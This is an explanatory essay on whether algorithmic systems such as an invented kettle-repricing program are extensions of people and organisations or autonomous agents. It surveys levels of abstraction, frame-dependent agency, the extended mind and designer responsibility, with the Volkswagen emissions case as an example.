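# Algorithmic systems as extensions of people and organisations or as autonomous agents

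## Two ways to describe the same program

An algorithmic system is software, together with the data and machinery it runs on, that turns inputs into decisions or actions. Spam filters, credit-scoring programs and airline pricing software are examples. People describe such systems in two ways. One is as an extension of a person or an organisation, part of how they perceive, decide or act, somewhat as a telescope is part of how an astronomer sees. The other is as an agent that itself chooses actions in pursuit of its own goals. Both descriptions are common in philosophy, computer science, economics and law, and both can apply to the same piece of software.

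### A shop and its repricing program

Suppose the manager of an online kitchenware shop has installed a program to set prices. Every hour, the program reads rival shops' prices and stock levels, forecasts how many units the shop would sell at several possible prices, and posts a new price without anyone at the shop approving it first.

The shop is invented, but its pricing program is ordinary. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) surveyed 185 such tools from 130 firms, based on the firms' advertising. Vendors typically promise to reprice hundreds or thousands of products within a few minutes, so an hourly schedule is slow by comparison. Vendors claim that 74 of the tools learn demand, and 58 of the tools track rivals' stock. Some cost a few dozen euros a month.

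Take one product, a kettle that costs the shop €20. Here is one morning's log.

| Hour | Cheapest rival with stock | What has changed | Shop's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | €30.00 | – | €29.50 |
| 10:00 | €28.00 | That rival has cut its price | €27.50 |
| 11:00 | €33.00 | That rival has sold out | €32.50 |
| 12:00 | €22.00 | Another rival has begun a clearance sale | €25.00 |

One way to explain these prices is to treat the program as an extension of the manager, who sees and acts through it. The manager wants to stay just below the cheapest rival but cannot watch every competitor all day. At ten o'clock the manager used the program to spot a price cut and beat it. At noon the price stopped at €25 because the manager refuses to sell a kettle for less than €5 above cost.

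The program can also be described as the company's pricing department. Perhaps no one person ever thought that the kettle should cost €32.50 at eleven. The manager supplied the margin, the warehouse the sales history and a software vendor the forecasting method, and the company combined them into a way of setting prices. If the company had employed six clerks who raised the price when a competitor ran out of stock, people would say that the company had raised it, and they can say the same when a program does it.

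We can also describe the program as an agent that seeks profit and responds to its rivals. In this description, it cut the price at ten because it expected to lose sales otherwise. At eleven it took advantage of the empty shelf. At noon it chose not to match the clearance price, because a kettle sold at €21.50 earns almost nothing.

All three accounts fit all four rows, so we can't use the log to choose between them, or even to tell what sort of program produced it. The first two accounts are versions of the extension reading and differ over whom the program extends; the third is the agent reading. Calzolari and Hanspach divide repricing tools into fixed-rule programs, whose behaviour the user or designer sets beforehand, and self-learning ones, which experiment with prices and adjust to the results. A fixed rule with no forecasting ("go 50 cents below the cheapest rival with stock, but never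 below €25") would have produced the same four prices. Knowing which kind of program the shop had bought would help a lot in guessing next month's prices, but it wouldn't settle whose act a price change is.

### The terms

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) gives a definition of "algorithmic system" that is neutral between the two descriptions. It applies the term to applications that perform tasks such as gathering, sorting and classifying data, making recommendations and making decisions, often with the help of mathematical optimisation. It also notes that a designer or operator usually sets the system's overall aim but often does not know what information the system relies on to reach a decision. The manager of the shop may well know what the program is for but be unable to say why the kettle costs €32.50.

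"Agent" is a harder word because it has two everyday senses. It can mean someone who acts for somebody else, like an estate agent, or someone who acts on purposes of their own, like a secret agent who goes rogue. Philosophers start from the second sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent, very generally, as a being with the capacity to act. The standard view explains action in terms of intention, though some philosophers hold that beings incapable of intentional action can be agents too.

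Economists start from the first sense. In principal-agent theory, a *principal* delegates a task to an agent without dictating every step, and the agent has different information and incentives. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) apply this scheme to software in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, with humans as principals. The repricing program's principal is whoever it acts for, which may be the manager or the company.

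Chan and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four features that increase a system's agency: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world with no human in between, it behaves as if designed or trained to achieve a measurable objective, and it makes coherent decisions over a long period. The repricing program scores high on the second feature, since nobody checks its prices. A self-learning version scores much higher on the first than a fixed rule does.

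A *goal* is an outcome to reach, or a quantity to increase or decrease, that makes some actions better than others. Sellers of repricing software often let the shop pick one from a menu. Calzolari and Hanspach describe a tool whose users choose strategies ranging from selling as much stock as possible to earning as much as possible per unit. This makes it hard to say that the program has "goals of its own", since it pursues profit because a manager chose that goal.

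A *policy* is a mapping from observations to actions. The 50-cent rule is a policy, and so is any table, formula or neural network that gives a price for every observation the program may receive. A policy need not mention a goal.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. Suppose the shop measures utility as euros of profit on kettles over the next hour. At ten o'clock the rival has just cut its price to €28, and the program forecasts an 80% chance that the cut will last the hour and a 20% chance that the rival will withdraw it. At €27.50 the shop earns €7.50 per kettle and would sell ten if the cut lasts and twelve if it doesn't. At €29.50 it earns €9.50 per kettle and would sell four if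 the cut lasts and ten if it doesn't.

Price of €27.50: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 78.0  
Price of €29.50: 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 95 = 49.4

So the lower price has the higher expected utility, and a program that maximises expected utility posts it.

The numbers have to reflect how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but burdened with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Whoever writes a utility function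 for the shop therefore decides how much worse a bad hour is than a middling one, even if they don't notice.

*Instrumental rationality* means choosing the means that best serve one's goals, given what one believes, whether or not the goals are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press it, his intentions and beliefs fit together perfectly well. Calling the repricing program instrumentally rational likewise doesn't imply that its goals are good.

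### Agents made from language models

Since about 2023, "agent" has had a third, technical meaning. A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces text; on its own, it answers a prompt and stops. The software developer Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from readers and found that people often meant different things by the word. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model receives a goal and outputs a request for an action, such as a web search or a database query. Surrounding software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which then outputs its next request, until a stopping condition ends the loop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) points out that this loop is older than language models and has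 the same shape as the sense-plan-act cycle of robotics. The repricing program's hourly round also has this shape.

The newer systems differ in where their policy comes from. *Building effective agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers write the sequence of steps beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and use of tools. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Foster (2026) similarly distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. On his account, an automated trading system carries out strategies that analysts designed, while a language-model agent given a goal in ordinary language works out a course of action that did not exist before anyone stated the goal.

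The shop manager could use a language-model agent instead of a repricing tool and tell it to "clear the kettles by March without losing money on them." The agent might look up rivals' prices, query the sales records and change the price. If sales were still slow, it might then propose selling kettles together with toasters, even though no one had written a rule for that. Foster admits that learning systems blur his distinction, since a program trained by trial and error can also behave in ways its designers did not foresee, and a language model is itself a fixed mathematical function when it runs. A self-learning repricing program is therefore hard to classify.

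The old ambiguity remains in the new jargon. Willison noticed that OpenAI told reporters that an agent is a system that does work independently "on behalf of the user". That definition includes a principal, while Willison's own mentions only a goal. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarises the work of an expert group that, like Willison, does not require the goals to belong to anyone in particular. The group describes systems that perceive and act with a degree of autonomy to achieve specific goals. So a developer who calls a product an agent is saying something about its architecture, which leaves open whether it is right to describe the product as an autonomous agent.

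### Three questions that sound like one

The question "Is the repricing program an extension of the shop, or an agent?" can mean at least three things, and an answer that is good for one meaning may be poor for another.

The choice between the two descriptions can be a question about prediction. Suppose a competitor who has never seen the code of a shop's pricing program wants to know what the shop will charge tomorrow if she cuts her own price tonight. Her best guess may be "It wants profit, so it will probably cut its price too." The vendor's engineer, who has the code, can make a better prediction by running it. Neither needs to decide what the program really is. Economists often treat expected utility theory in the same way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using it to predict people's choices correctly even if it misdescribes what goes on in their heads.

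The disagreement can also be about truth, since someone may accept that talk of goals predicts the prices well and still insist that the program is only arithmetic. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that a correct description in terms of algorithms does not make a description in terms of agency incorrect. Describing a human being as a mass of neurons passing signals is right for some medical purposes, but to explain why people vote as they do or keep their promises, one has to describe them as agents with intentions. This reply counters the inference from "it is only code" to "it has no goals". It does not establish that this particular program has goals, since everything in the shop, including the kettle, has some lower-level description. If descriptions at different levels can be true together, the two readings may not conflict. Whether they do depends on how one chooses a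 level of abstraction, that is, which features of the system one observes and which one ignores.

Finally, it can be a question about which description should govern praise, blame and design. Facts about prediction settle much less of this question than people tend to assume. Chan and colleagues call some algorithmic systems agentic but insist that this shifts no moral responsibility from humans to the system. They note that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm, even though the employee is clearly an agent. Willison is willing to say that a language-model agent pursues a goal, but he denies that it can be held accountable for anything. Other writers regard the agency of AI systems as a myth that hides the people behind them. Chan and colleagues, who discuss this view, share the worry about hidden people but think that refusing to speak of agency makes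 it harder to notice when people are handing over control.

Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. A manager who says "The algorithm raised the price, not me" may be accurately describing how the price came about, but is offering that description as an excuse. A critic who replies that software cannot really want anything is disputing the wrong point, because the excuse would be no better if software could want things.

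Suppose the water company finds bacteria in the mains and tells the town to boil its water. Rival shops sell out of kettles within the hour, and the program raises the price to €90. Customers want to know who has overcharged them. Someone who sees the program as an extension of the manager will ask what the manager told it to do and should have been watching, while someone who sees it as a profit-seeking agent will ask what else such a program might do that nobody ordered. There is some reason to ask the second question, since Calzolari and Hanspach cite simulations in which self-learning pricing programs reached collusive prices. The manager has to decide before the next hourly update whether to write a new rule, choose a new goal or switch the program off.

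## How the chosen level of abstraction decides what counts as an agent

A rival shop sees the repricing program's prices, and the vendor's engineer sees its code, so they can disagree about whether the program is an agent without either being mistaken. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders propose a way to sort out such disagreements. They ask anyone who describes a system to state which of its features the description covers before arguing about what the system is.

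### Choosing what to observe

The procedure begins with *observables*. An observable is a variable with a specified range of values and a statement of the feature it stands for. The range {red, amber, green} is enough for a traffic light in Rome, but a light in Oxford needs a fourth value because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle. The statement of the feature matters too. If one researcher records people's height in feet and another in metres, they may write down the same kind of number, but they are using different observables.

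A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. In Floridi and Sanders's wine example, a taster looks at bouquet, colour and acidity. A buyer could not place an order from these alone, and looks at maker, vintage and price instead. Whoever runs the cellar looks at serving temperature and the number of bottles left.

The next step is to describe the system's *behaviour*, meaning the combinations of values that actually occur. Four traffic lights at a crossing could all show green as far as their ranges go, but if they work properly they never do. For the shop, let *r* be the cheapest price among rivals with stock and *p* the shop's own price. The fixed rule that would have produced the morning's log then has this behaviour:

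p = the larger of (r − €0.50) and €25.00

A system can look erratic because of what a level of abstraction leaves out. Floridi and Sanders imagine someone watching a chess game who can see only which pieces are in each file, the columns that run from one player to the other. A rook that advances along its file seems not to move, and captures seem to happen at random. A second observer who sees only the ranks, or rows, is just as baffled, but the two sets of observations together reveal the whole game, in which nothing happens by chance.

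### Running the program through three tests

At a given level, Floridi and Sanders treat a system as a set of states with rules for passing from one to another. They call it an agent if it passes three tests:

- *Interactivity*: it can respond to a stimulus by changing state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change state without any stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

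None of these tests involves consciousness or even a goal, and their results depend on what one observes and for how long. A stone fails the interactivity test if someone watches it for ten seconds from ten metres away, but over a longer period it interacts with its surroundings by eroding, absorbing heat by day and releasing it at night.

Now suppose the shop has bought a simple self-learning program. It chooses between two prices, 50 cents or 10 cents below the cheapest rival with stock, and stores an estimate of the hourly profit from each. Every hour it posts the price with the higher estimate, except that about one hour in a hundred, at random, it tries the other. It then replaces the estimate for the price it used with the average of the old estimate and that hour's profit. The vendor set the starting estimates at €76 for the 50-cent gap and €60 for the 10-cent gap.

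The cheapest rival stays at €30, and it turns out that customers don't care about 40 cents. The shop sells eight kettles an hour either way. At €29.50 it earns 8 × €9.50 = €76.00, so that estimate stays put. At €29.90 it earns 8 × €9.90 = €79.20, and three experiments move the other estimate like this:

€60.00 → €69.60 → €74.40 → €76.80

After the third experiment, which on average comes about 300 hours in, the program switches to €29.90.

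The rival's owner can see only prices and stock. At her level of abstraction, the program is an agent because it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive because the shop's price follows hers when she changes it. It is autonomous because the shop's price occasionally jumps for an hour while nothing else she can see changes. It is adaptable because, when she charges €30, it sets a price of €29.50 for roughly the first fortnight and €29.90 after that.

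The engineer's level includes everything on the rival's level, plus the two estimates, the random-number generator and the code. The program is still interactive and autonomous at this level. But its instruction to post the price with the higher estimate has not changed since the first day. Only a stored number has changed, and at this level that number is part of the program's state. The program therefore fails the adaptability test and is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders likewise conclude that learning software in general is an agent for a user who cannot see the code, but merely follows rules for one who can.

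| Program | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50-cent rule | Prices and stock | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fixed 50-cent rule | Prices only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-learning | Prices and stock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-learning | Prices, stock, estimates and code | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The fixed rule's success in the second row is awkward for the method. The rule fits on one line, yet it passes all three tests because the observer cannot see stock levels. In the morning's log, a rival sold out at eleven. Suppose its website kept listing the kettle at €28. The observer would then see the shop's price jump from €27.50 to €32.50 for no visible reason. If the rival stayed out of stock for a month, the program would seem to have learned to ignore it.

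Extra information can make a system count as an agent as well as rule it out. In 1961 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, described a machine made of some 300 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose a move, then added beads after a win or a draw and removed them after a loss. Someone who watches one game cannot see the machine learn, so at that level it isn't adaptable and doesn't count as an agent. Over a whole tournament its play improves, so it does count as one. If the observer also looks inside the boxes and reads the instructions, it no longer counts, because the rule for adding and removing beads never changes.

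A person's learning would also look like a change of state under a fixed rule if somebody could write down the laws by which neurons alter their connections. Nobody can do this, so people still pass the test. But it seems odd that a discovery in neuroscience could stop us all from being agents. One can conclude either that adaptability, in this sense, is a poor mark of agency or, as Floridi and Sanders hold, that agency is always relative to a level of abstraction.

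### Moral agency without responsibility

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), also by Floridi and Sanders, extends the method to ethics. It treats any agent that can act for good or evil as a moral agent, and it models morality as a threshold on the observables. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the town decides that in an emergency nobody should sell household goods for more than three times what they cost, which limits the kettle to €60. The program violates this threshold when it posts €90 during the boil-water notice, so at the rival's level of abstraction it is an evil agent.

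On this account, a moral agent does not need free will, mental states or responsibility, and animals and organisations can qualify too. A rescue dog that finds a buried skier is the source of something good, whether or not it deserves moral credit. Similarly, we can identify the program as the source of a bad price and then cap, repair or delete it without first settling whether it meant any harm or deserves blame.

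The separation is useful, but it has an odd result when combined with the adaptability test. If the vendor publishes the code, the public can move to a level of abstraction at which the program is not an agent, and so not a moral agent, whereas it remains one if the vendor keeps the code secret. Floridi and Sanders could answer that the customers have paid €90 in both cases and that only the description of the source has changed. That seems right, but then the description does not help much in deciding who should answer for the price.

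In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They distinguish the user's level of abstraction from the designer's and imagine that a table controls the program. If the program cannot modify the table, a difference between it and a human being is visible at the designer's level but may be hidden at the user's. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. The fixed 50-cent rule would be a program of this sort, since someone at the vendor could have written out every price in advance.

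They argue that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even in the harder case of a program with a fully modifiable table, which is capable of a kind of learning and intentionality and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. The kettle example makes this plausible. No engineer typed in "€90", but an engineer decided that the program could rewrite its own table, and also decided how it would revise its estimates, which prices it could try and whether there would be an upper limit.

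Grodzinsky and colleagues deny that a program with an unmodifiable table is a moral agent. This may contradict Floridi and Sanders, because a fixed rule can pass their three tests at a level of abstraction that hides enough detail. The claim that designers stay responsible is easier to reconcile with the earlier view. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* does not require a moral agent to be responsible for anything, so one could accept that the program is a moral agent and still hold its designers responsible.

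*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) makes a more basic objection. It denies that any level of abstraction is natural, and it argues that the level Floridi and Sanders use to identify moral agents is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality. A single threshold on the price of a kettle does leave a lot out, since it treats a shop that charged €61 by accident as just as evil as one that deliberately charged €600. But if no level is natural, anyone who prefers a different level also has to defend that choice.

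### Marr's levels and Newell's knowledge level

Earlier researchers had also divided systems into levels, usually without making agency depend on the choice. The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, proposed three in 1982. The *computational* level describes what a system computes and why that suits the task. For the repricing program, this is the mapping from market conditions to a profitable price. The *algorithmic* level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure that turns one into the other, here the two estimates and their midpoint rule. The *implementational* level describes the physical machinery, here the vendor's server. One computation can have several algorithms, and one algorithm can run on many machines. Understanding the program fully would take all three descriptions, and choosing one of them does not decide whether the program is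 an agent.

The computer scientist Allen Newell's *knowledge level*, also from 1982, is closer to the agent reading. At this level, an observer describes a system only by its goals and knowledge, and predicts that it will take whatever action it knows will serve those goals. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational holder of beliefs and desires, is similar.) Even the fixed 50-cent rule is an agent at the knowledge level, because it knows the rivals' prices and aims to undercut them without going below €25. The rule never learns, but Newell's description doesn't require learning. So Newell would count this program as an agent, even though Floridi and Sanders exclude it when its inputs are observable.

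Floridi and Sanders treat levels as part of the analysis, whereas they read Newell as treating them as part of how the system itself is organised. They also complain that Marr and Dennett each treat their favoured levels as the right ones without defending the choice.

### Four conditions and a frame for each

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, approach the question from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from experience which actions earn a reward. They adapt a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and other researchers, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system itself does not determine, and they call the set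 of these choices a *reference frame*. A reference frame includes more than a level of abstraction, because it also fixes where the system ends and which goals count.

An agent's boundary can be drawn in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick. When someone uses the stick to tap their way down a dark corridor, it is natural to count it as part of what is exploring, but when they put it on a table and look at it, it is another object in the room. Similarly, we can draw a thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or include the heater it switches. Abel and colleagues also cite work by Jiang on learning programs built from neural networks, where the boundary might include the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice of boundary can even affect which policy is best.

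Whether the kettle program passes Floridi and Sanders's autonomy test depends on whether its random-number generator lies inside the boundary. If it does, the program runs its occasional experiments unprompted; otherwise the program is just responding to another input and fails the test. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, makes a related objection to all three of their tests. He argues that an octopus's tentacles also pass them but are not agents, because we can understand what a tentacle does only by reference to the whole octopus. Anyone who sees the program as an extension of the shop will likewise deny that it is an agent.

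**Source of action.** A bird that flaps its wings does something, while a wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it does not. It is less clear whether a thermostat or the person who turned its dial warmed a room to 20°. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and others, whose causal definition of an agent gives different answers depending on which variables the causal model includes. A model of the shop that includes only rivals' prices and the shop's price leaves out the manager, who picked the program's goal from a menu.

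**Goal.** Any system that produces outputs can be described as if it had a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a *reward function* gives a number to each outcome or action, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. If the reward is always zero, every policy has a total of zero, so every policy is the best one. Even a program that charged €1,000 for each kettle would count as optimal. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which goal a system has. Some further principle has to rule out trivial goals, such as preferring simpler goals or asking whether talk of a goal helps to explain anything.

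Whether a thermostat adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A working thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. If any change in output counts, it adapts every time it switches the heater. If only a change in the mapping from temperature to heater counts, it never adapts, because it always does the same thing at the same temperature. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Floridi and Sanders's earlier test counts only changes of rule. What counted as the rule then depended on whether the observer could see the two estimates.

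Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof or, so far, a mathematical definition of a reference frame. Of their four claims, some are more general than others. They say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, but about the source of action they claim only that in some cases two plausible choices of variables give opposite answers. For some systems, perhaps including a brick and a healthy adult, every sensible frame may therefore give the same answer. The argument is strongest for thermostats and repricing programs, about which people already disagree.

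### Does this make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame "arbitrary". If this means that any frame is as good as any other, asking whether the program is an agent is pointless, because anyone can choose a frame that gives the answer they want. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to frame-dependence on similar grounds, arguing that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of a system. It proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information and reserving genuine agency for the highest.

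Something can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger who walks towards the back of a moving train is going backwards relative to the seats and forwards relative to the track, and both are matters of fact. The proposed alternative also needs a frame. It requires a system with any potential for agency to have a sensory mechanism that links its environment to its internal states, so somebody has to decide where the environment stops. For the kettle program, that again means deciding whether the random-number generator is part of the system or part of its environment.

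Floridi and Sanders had answered the charge of arbitrariness two decades earlier. They wrote that it is a mistake to think "anything goes" as long as one states one's level of abstraction, because levels can be compared. One level may use the same data more fully than another, fit better with other levels, or explain and predict more of what someone wants to know, so the purpose of an analysis narrows the choice of level.

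The rival's owner wants to know what the shop will charge tomorrow. If she ignores stock levels, she will sometimes be badly wrong, but she can fix this by checking which products are sold out. If the shop uses the fixed 50-cent rule, it then no longer looks like an agent. We can tell that the second row of the table was a bad frame for her purpose without knowing what agency ultimately is. If the shop uses the self-learning program, she can't see the code, and treating the program as something that adapts to the market may be the best she can do. The engineer who has to find out why a kettle was priced at €90 can examine the code, and so has no good reason to look only at the prices.

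This suggests a milder reading of "arbitrary", in which nothing in the system itself determines the frame. Abel and colleagues leave room for this reading, since they regard the choice of frames as an open problem and suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle. It may well be possible to rank their frames, even though they don't yet know how.

A purpose won't always narrow the choice to one frame, however. The engineer could draw the boundary around the program alone or include the settings the manager chose, and either might help to explain the €90 price. People can also pick a purpose to suit themselves. The manager, facing angry customers, has a motive to describe the program at the level of prices alone, where it seems to learn and act unaided. That level is useful to a competitor trying to guess tomorrow's price, but not to customers who want to know who could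 have stopped the price at €60, because it leaves out the settings page, where the manager might have entered a maximum.

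## The system as an extension of a person or an organisation

A description that includes the settings page also includes the manager. To see how much of the pricing the manager still does, it helps to split an action into four steps: sensing what is going on, modelling what would happen under different choices, deciding what to do, and executing the decision.

| Step | What the program does | What the manager keeps |
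|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reads rivals' prices and stock | Choosing which rivals to watch |
| Modelling | Forecasts sales at several prices | Noticing things the program has no data on, such as a boil-water notice |
| Deciding | Picks a price | Choosing the goal and the €25 minimum |
| Executing | Posts the price | Sending out the kettles, or switching the program off |

Scale is much of what the program adds. Suppose the shop sells 2,000 products and compares each with five rivals, so there are 10,000 prices to check every hour. At ten seconds per price, the manager would need almost 28 hours to check them all once. The program amplifies the manager's sensing and executing, much as binoculars and a megaphone would.

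Deciding is more complicated. If the shop uses the fixed 50-cent rule, there is no modelling, and whoever wrote the rule has already made the decision, like someone who sets up a standing order at a bank. With the self-learning program, the manager has chosen only what counts as a good result, and the program finds the price. The fixed rule can easily be seen as an extension, but whether the self-learning program can too depends on what we require of an extension.

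Even a simple extension can change the person who uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* discusses the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who calls artefacts "active mediators" of how people perceive and act. For example, if the program's dashboard shows profit margins in large green figures and leaves out customers' complaints, the manager will probably think more about margins.

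### Can a pricing program be part of someone's mind?

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that thinking can extend outside the head. One of its examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently. Their general rule, the *parity principle*, is that if we would count a process as cognitive in the head, we should also count it as cognitive elsewhere.

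They apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. Four features make his case convincing:

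- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are less sure of the last condition, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

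The €25 minimum meets these criteria well. The manager chose it, typed it in, can look it up in seconds and relies on it all day. The €32.50 price at eleven o'clock meets them poorly, because the manager never accepted that figure and may not have seen it until after the program posted it. Otto also reads his notebook and then walks to 53rd Street himself, whereas the repricing program both sets the price and posts it.

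Perhaps the program could still be part of the manager's thinking without holding the manager's beliefs. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in Clark and Chalmers's argument. The first is that a processing device, such as a calculator that someone always carries and uses, can be part of a mind. The second is that a particular belief can lie outside the brain, which she finds more contentious. If a manager plans every sale by trying out prices in the forecasting tool, the tool might count as part of the manager's mind under the first claim, even if the hourly prices are nobody's beliefs.

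In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that both claims confuse being connected to a thinker with being part of one. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Neurons make muscles contract but are not part of the muscles. They argue that whether something belongs to a mind depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that cognition involves representations whose meaning, unlike that of a stop sign, does not derive from social convention. They also think the evidence shows that brains process information differently from notebooks and gadgets.

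Clark answered in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the two sides were largely talking past each other. He has also said that nobody thought just any coupling would do, and that the coupling has to make information ready for use in solving a problem. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, goes further and denies there is a fallacy. She argues that, given a rough idea of what cognition is, coupling is the best guide to where a cognitive system ends. Neurons may not be part of muscles, but both are part of a neuromuscular system. Otto's brain can supply the non-conventional meaning that Adams and Aizawa ask for, since they don't require every part of a cognitive process to have it. Human quirks are also a poor test of what is cognitive. People can usually remember strings of five to seven letters, but an animal with a different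 limit would still have a memory.

Piredda's reply is persuasive about Otto, but it depends entirely on the quality of the coupling, which is where the case for the repricing program is weakest. Customers don't need to know where the mind ends to ask who raised the price. A walking stick can be part of how someone walks without being part of their mind, and the program can likewise be part of how the manager sets prices.

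### Designer, artefact and user

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, develops the extension reading using a standard account of action. On this account, an agent's mental states, including an intention to act, cause an outward bodily event that affects someone it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computers plausibly meet all of these conditions except having mental states. Even if we described some of a computer's states as mental, she argues, it would lack an intention to act that arises from freedom. For example, two people may have the same beliefs and desires and both have a gun, yet only one forms the intention to shoot.

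Johnson doesn't conclude that computers are morally neutral. Their designers set them up to respond to inputs in particular ways, and she calls this directedness the computer's own *intentionality*. When a person uses a computer, the designer's, the artefact's and the user's intentionality combine to produce the action. The artefact is in effect a prosthetic, because the user could not act in the same way without it.

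Johnson tests this on a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Nobody intended to kill that child, and the people who designed and laid the mine had finished their work long before. But it would be wrong to treat the explosion like a rockfall, since a designer made the mine respond to pressure and soldiers put it in the field. Johnson reaches the same conclusion about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns which methods work best. Its designer and user may not know exactly how it gets in, but in her view that only means they took a risk when they built and launched it, and the designer, the program and the user still acted together.

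On this view, the €90 kettle is a simple case. The vendor built a program that raises prices when rivals sell out, the manager started it, and the program posted the price. It does not matter that neither the vendor nor the manager had €90 in mind.

Johnson's argument that computers lack freedom is harder to assess. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, and says we can't know whether the unpredictability of some computers resembles it in the way that matters morally. That is a reason not to call computers moral agents, but it doesn't show that no computer could ever be one. Her point about origins doesn't show this either, because children also owe their existence and much of their character to other people, and they grow up to be agents. What a program does can still be described as a joint action, though, because a designer and a user can contribute to it whether or not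 the program is also an agent.

Floridi and Sanders allow an observer to leave designers and users out of the description if the purpose calls for it. Johnson replies that levels of abstraction which separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to whether it is a moral agent. In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) accept that levels of abstraction are useful for some purposes but think they can be dangerous when they hide the people behind a system. They argue that where agency and responsibility are at stake, we should describe computer systems in ways that keep them tethered to the people who create and deploy them. Because this advice concerns how we describe a system, it would still apply to a program that behaved very independently.

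### The Volkswagen software

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that used sensor readings to detect emissions tests. During a test, the software switched on equipment that reduced emissions. It switched the equipment off in normal driving, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

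Johnson and a co-author later analysed the case. They treat top management as the user, because it commissioned a car that would both perform well and pass the test. The engineers were the designers, and the software was the artefact. Management said the engineers had decided on the trick by themselves. Even if that is true, management set the goals, and it may have created a culture in which engineers were afraid to say they couldn't meet them. Johnson and her co-author count managers, engineers and software as joint sources of the fraud, but hold only people responsible, because only people had intentions.

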